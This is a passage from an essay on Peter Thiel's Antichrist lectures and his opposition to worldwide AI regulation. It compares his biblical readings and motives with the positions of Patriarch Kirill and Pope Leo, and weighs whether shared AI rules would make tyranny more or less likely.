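Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. A Christian non-profit, the Acts 17 Collective, organised them and kept them off the record (Fortune, 2025, *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures*), but recordings soon reached the press. When he gave another series in Rome in March 2026, Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel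 brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). Another series, in Nashville, ended on 19 October. Thiel and Sam Wolfe have also co-written two essays on the Antichrist for First Things, a conservative religious magazine.

Thiel believes that progress stalled around the time of the Moon landing because people had become too concerned with safety, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (2026). In his account, nuclear weapons, climate change and AI make people fear their own technology and want protection from it. No country can provide that alone, because banning dangerous AI achieves little if a rival keeps developing it. People therefore ask for treaties, common rules and eventually an authority that can enforce them everywhere. Whoever took over that authority would rule the world, and nobody could escape him by fleeing to another country.

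Thiel therefore expects the Antichrist to be a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). In San Francisco, Thiel said the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to The Week's *Religion*. Yudkowsky wants to prevent the development of AI that matches human intelligence, and Thiel once helped fund his research institute. Thiel also calls critics of technology "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He means that they are helping to build institutions a tyrant could later use, not that they knowingly serve evil.

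Thiel is less clear about who the Antichrist is. The Insider summarizes his Antichrist as a worldwide system of government, but he has also discussed whether individual people might qualify. After the last Nashville lecture, a local reporter named Motycka complained in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that Thiel had spoken for about six hours without delivering what he had promised.

Thiel is right that a worldwide limit on AI would need inspectors with access to data centres, and that a government could misuse that access. His argument that shared rules would lead to a single ruler is less convincing. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and this did not lead to a world government. Thiel could rightly reply that computer chips would be far more useful to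 a tyrant than refrigerants, but that is a reason to limit the inspectors' powers and divide them among several states, much as democracies divide power at home.

Thiel also overlooks how much AI could help a tyrant even without a treaty to exploit. If AI frees rulers from needing people who might refuse orders, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns, leaving AI unregulated could also prepare the way for the Antichrist. In *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, Chua-Eoan (2026) notes the related paradox that Thiel warns of a global empire that suppresses freedom, yet wants a technological system to restrain evil.

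### The verse and the novella

Thiel's main biblical text is 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul writes that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". According to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, Thiel reads the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan and applies it to people who want to regulate AI.

Paul does not mention the Antichrist or the "lawless one" in that letter. He is writing about people the end will take by surprise, and a few lines later he tells his readers to stay awake. Many scholars think he was quoting a slogan of Roman rule. That would help Thiel a little, because Rome did offer protection in exchange for obedience. But Yudkowsky constantly warns of disaster, and the people in Paul's sentence expect none, so the verse better describes a company that assures the public its AI is safe.

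Thiel bases his picture of the Antichrist largely on *A Short Story of the Antichrist*, which the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who brings peace and wins the world's gratitude. He summons a council and offers the Catholics, the Orthodox and the Protestants what each has always wanted, and most accept. Then Elder John, who leads the few remaining Orthodox, asks him what he believes about Christ, and the Antichrist cannot answer.

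In Solovyov's story, Elder John exposes the Antichrist without asking about his policies. This fits 1 John 2:22, which defines an antichrist as anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ. By this standard, a bishop who supports AI regulation is less likely to be an antichrist than an atheist who opposes it. The story should trouble Kirill too, because most of its churchmen give in to a ruler who grants their requests, and Kirill thanked the Duma for laws his Church had asked for.

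Kevin Deal, an Episcopal priest, calls Thiel's warnings heretical. The Week quotes his objection that the Antichrist in the Bible is "a foil to Christ" and not "a tool to sow fear or division". The Jesuit writer James Martin told The Advocate that Thiel knows as much about the Antichrist as Martin does about AI, "which is to say not a lot".

David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University in New York, studied the lectures more closely. RELEVANT reports that he found a fairly standard American evangelical worldview beneath the Greek and the footnotes. Thiel has said he talks about the Antichrist because nobody else does, but Gibson points out that American Christians have been preoccupied with the end times for centuries. He also thinks Thiel misreads Pope Benedict XVI, whose writing on the apocalypse concerned the future of the Church, not when the world would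 end.

Benedict is an especially awkward authority for Thiel because he evidently thought that people could build a worldwide institution without preparing the way for the Antichrist. In his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict called for "a true world political authority" to deal with disarmament, food security and the environment, among other things. He wanted law to limit this authority and local bodies to keep whatever tasks they could do themselves.

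### Thiel's interests and his quarrel with the Pope

Thiel would profit from the policy he recommends. Palantir sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments and benefits from light oversight. Thiel also invested early in dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist is "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio".

This means that listeners should check Thiel's argument with particular care, but it doesn't prove that he is insincere, and Lichtenberg doesn't claim that it does. Thiel opposed regulation on political grounds long before the present AI boom, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". His firm, Founders Fund, also helped to lead a February 2026 investment round in Anthropic, whose chief executive wants more regulation.

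Thiel is also one of the encyclical's harshest critics. At the Aspen Ideas Festival, he said Leo was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" because his demands could make the United States lose the AI race to China, according to Common Dreams, citing CNN. In Nashville, he said that Leo and Barack Obama were using the public's dislike of AI to gain popularity, and that the encyclical was meant to distract from child abuse in the Catholic Church, The Insider reported from Politico's recordings. Thiel's claims about Leo's motives, even if true, would not show that Leo is wrong about AI.

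Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter in support of the Pope, responded to the objection about China by saying that Thiel had influenced Vice President JD Vance's conversion to Catholicism and was now telling wealthy audiences that the leader of that faith works for a communist government. That is a fair complaint about Thiel's behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that Leo wrote to Catholics all over the world and did not ask the United States to restrain itself alone. Leo also does not oppose technology in general. In November 2025 he told a forum of AI developers that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's work of creation.

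The Chinese government is unlikely to follow a pope's instructions, so Thiel still has reason to worry that China will win if the United States limits its own AI companies. Amodei, who does want a law, opposes a complete pause for a similar reason. But Thiel also objects to every country accepting the same limits, which he sees as the beginnings of a world government. Together, his two arguments rule out almost any effective limit on AI.

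### Three answers from one tradition

| | Kirill | Leo | Thiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | People stop judging for themselves, and AI may escape their control | People hand their responsibility to machines or use AI to dominate others | Fear of AI makes people accept a world government |
| Who should hold AI in check? | People of faith, and also the state in his Duma speech | Governments, companies and everyone who uses AI | No worldwide authority |
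| What is a nation's role? | Russia has an additional responsibility | All nations share the responsibility | The United States must not lose to China |
| What is Scripture for? | To show how serious the danger is and what it may lead to | To explain why every person matters | To identify the danger |

Kirill and Thiel agree about much of the Antichrist prophecy. Both expect one man to rule the whole world, and both think people will welcome him because he seems to be a benefactor. In 2019 Kirill called "control from a single point" a harbinger of the Antichrist. A worldwide AI regulator would fit that description, as would a company that collected everyone's data. In 2024 he said that the devil spreads fear to paralyse people's will, which is close to what Thiel says about fear of AI.

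Kirill and Thiel disagree about how the Antichrist will gain power. Kirill thinks AI may weaken people's moral judgement until they accept him, so he wants strict control of AI. Thiel thinks people will accept him because he promises to control AI, so he opposes such control. Each could find support in Revelation 13, though the chapter does not settle the question. Kirill could cite the image that speaks and the people who worship it, while Thiel could cite the beast's authority over every nation and its power to decide who may buy and sell.

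Both men also use the idea of the restrainer, the power that holds off the Antichrist. Thiel borrows heavily from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist from whom Dugin took the political version of the idea. But in San Francisco, according to recordings obtained by the Guardian, Thiel called America the natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist. Any country strong enough to stop a world ruler may also be strong enough to become one, but Kirill has said nothing as candid about Russia.

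Kirill and Thiel also both flattered their audiences by assigning them a special mission. Kirill told the Council that Russia had an additional responsibility. Five weeks earlier, Thiel had closed his Nashville lectures by calling the city "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and telling his listeners to "fight", according to *The Global Capital of Protestantism* in Hale's newsletter, Letters from Leo.

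To get from the prophecy to a policy, a believer has to add a claim about which policy makes the Antichrist's rule more likely. Suppose that his rule would do harm *L*, and that its probability is *p* if countries regulate AI together and *q* if they do not. The expected harm is *pL* with regulation and *qL* without it, so on this ground regulation is better only if *p* is smaller than *q*. Believers can learn from Revelation that *L* is enormous, but not which probability is smaller. If they call the harm infinite, the comparison fails, because any chance of infinite harm makes the expected harm infinite, with or without regulation.

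Estimating *p* and *q* requires finding out whether AI weakens human judgement, whether inspectors abuse their powers and whether AI lets rulers do without their subjects. People can study these questions without settling what John meant by the beast. Christians who expect the Antichrist and atheists who fear an ordinary dictator need the same evidence.

Leo's principle doesn't settle policy either. Two Catholics who believe equally in human dignity could disagree about how long a company should wait before using a powerful new model. But they could see how their chosen rule affected people, and change it if it failed, without giving up any belief about God. Thiel has made it harder for himself to change his mind, because he would have to accept help from people he has called legionnaires of the Antichrist. Kirill could change his mind more easily, because he said only that the fulfilment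 of the prophecies "seems" closer.
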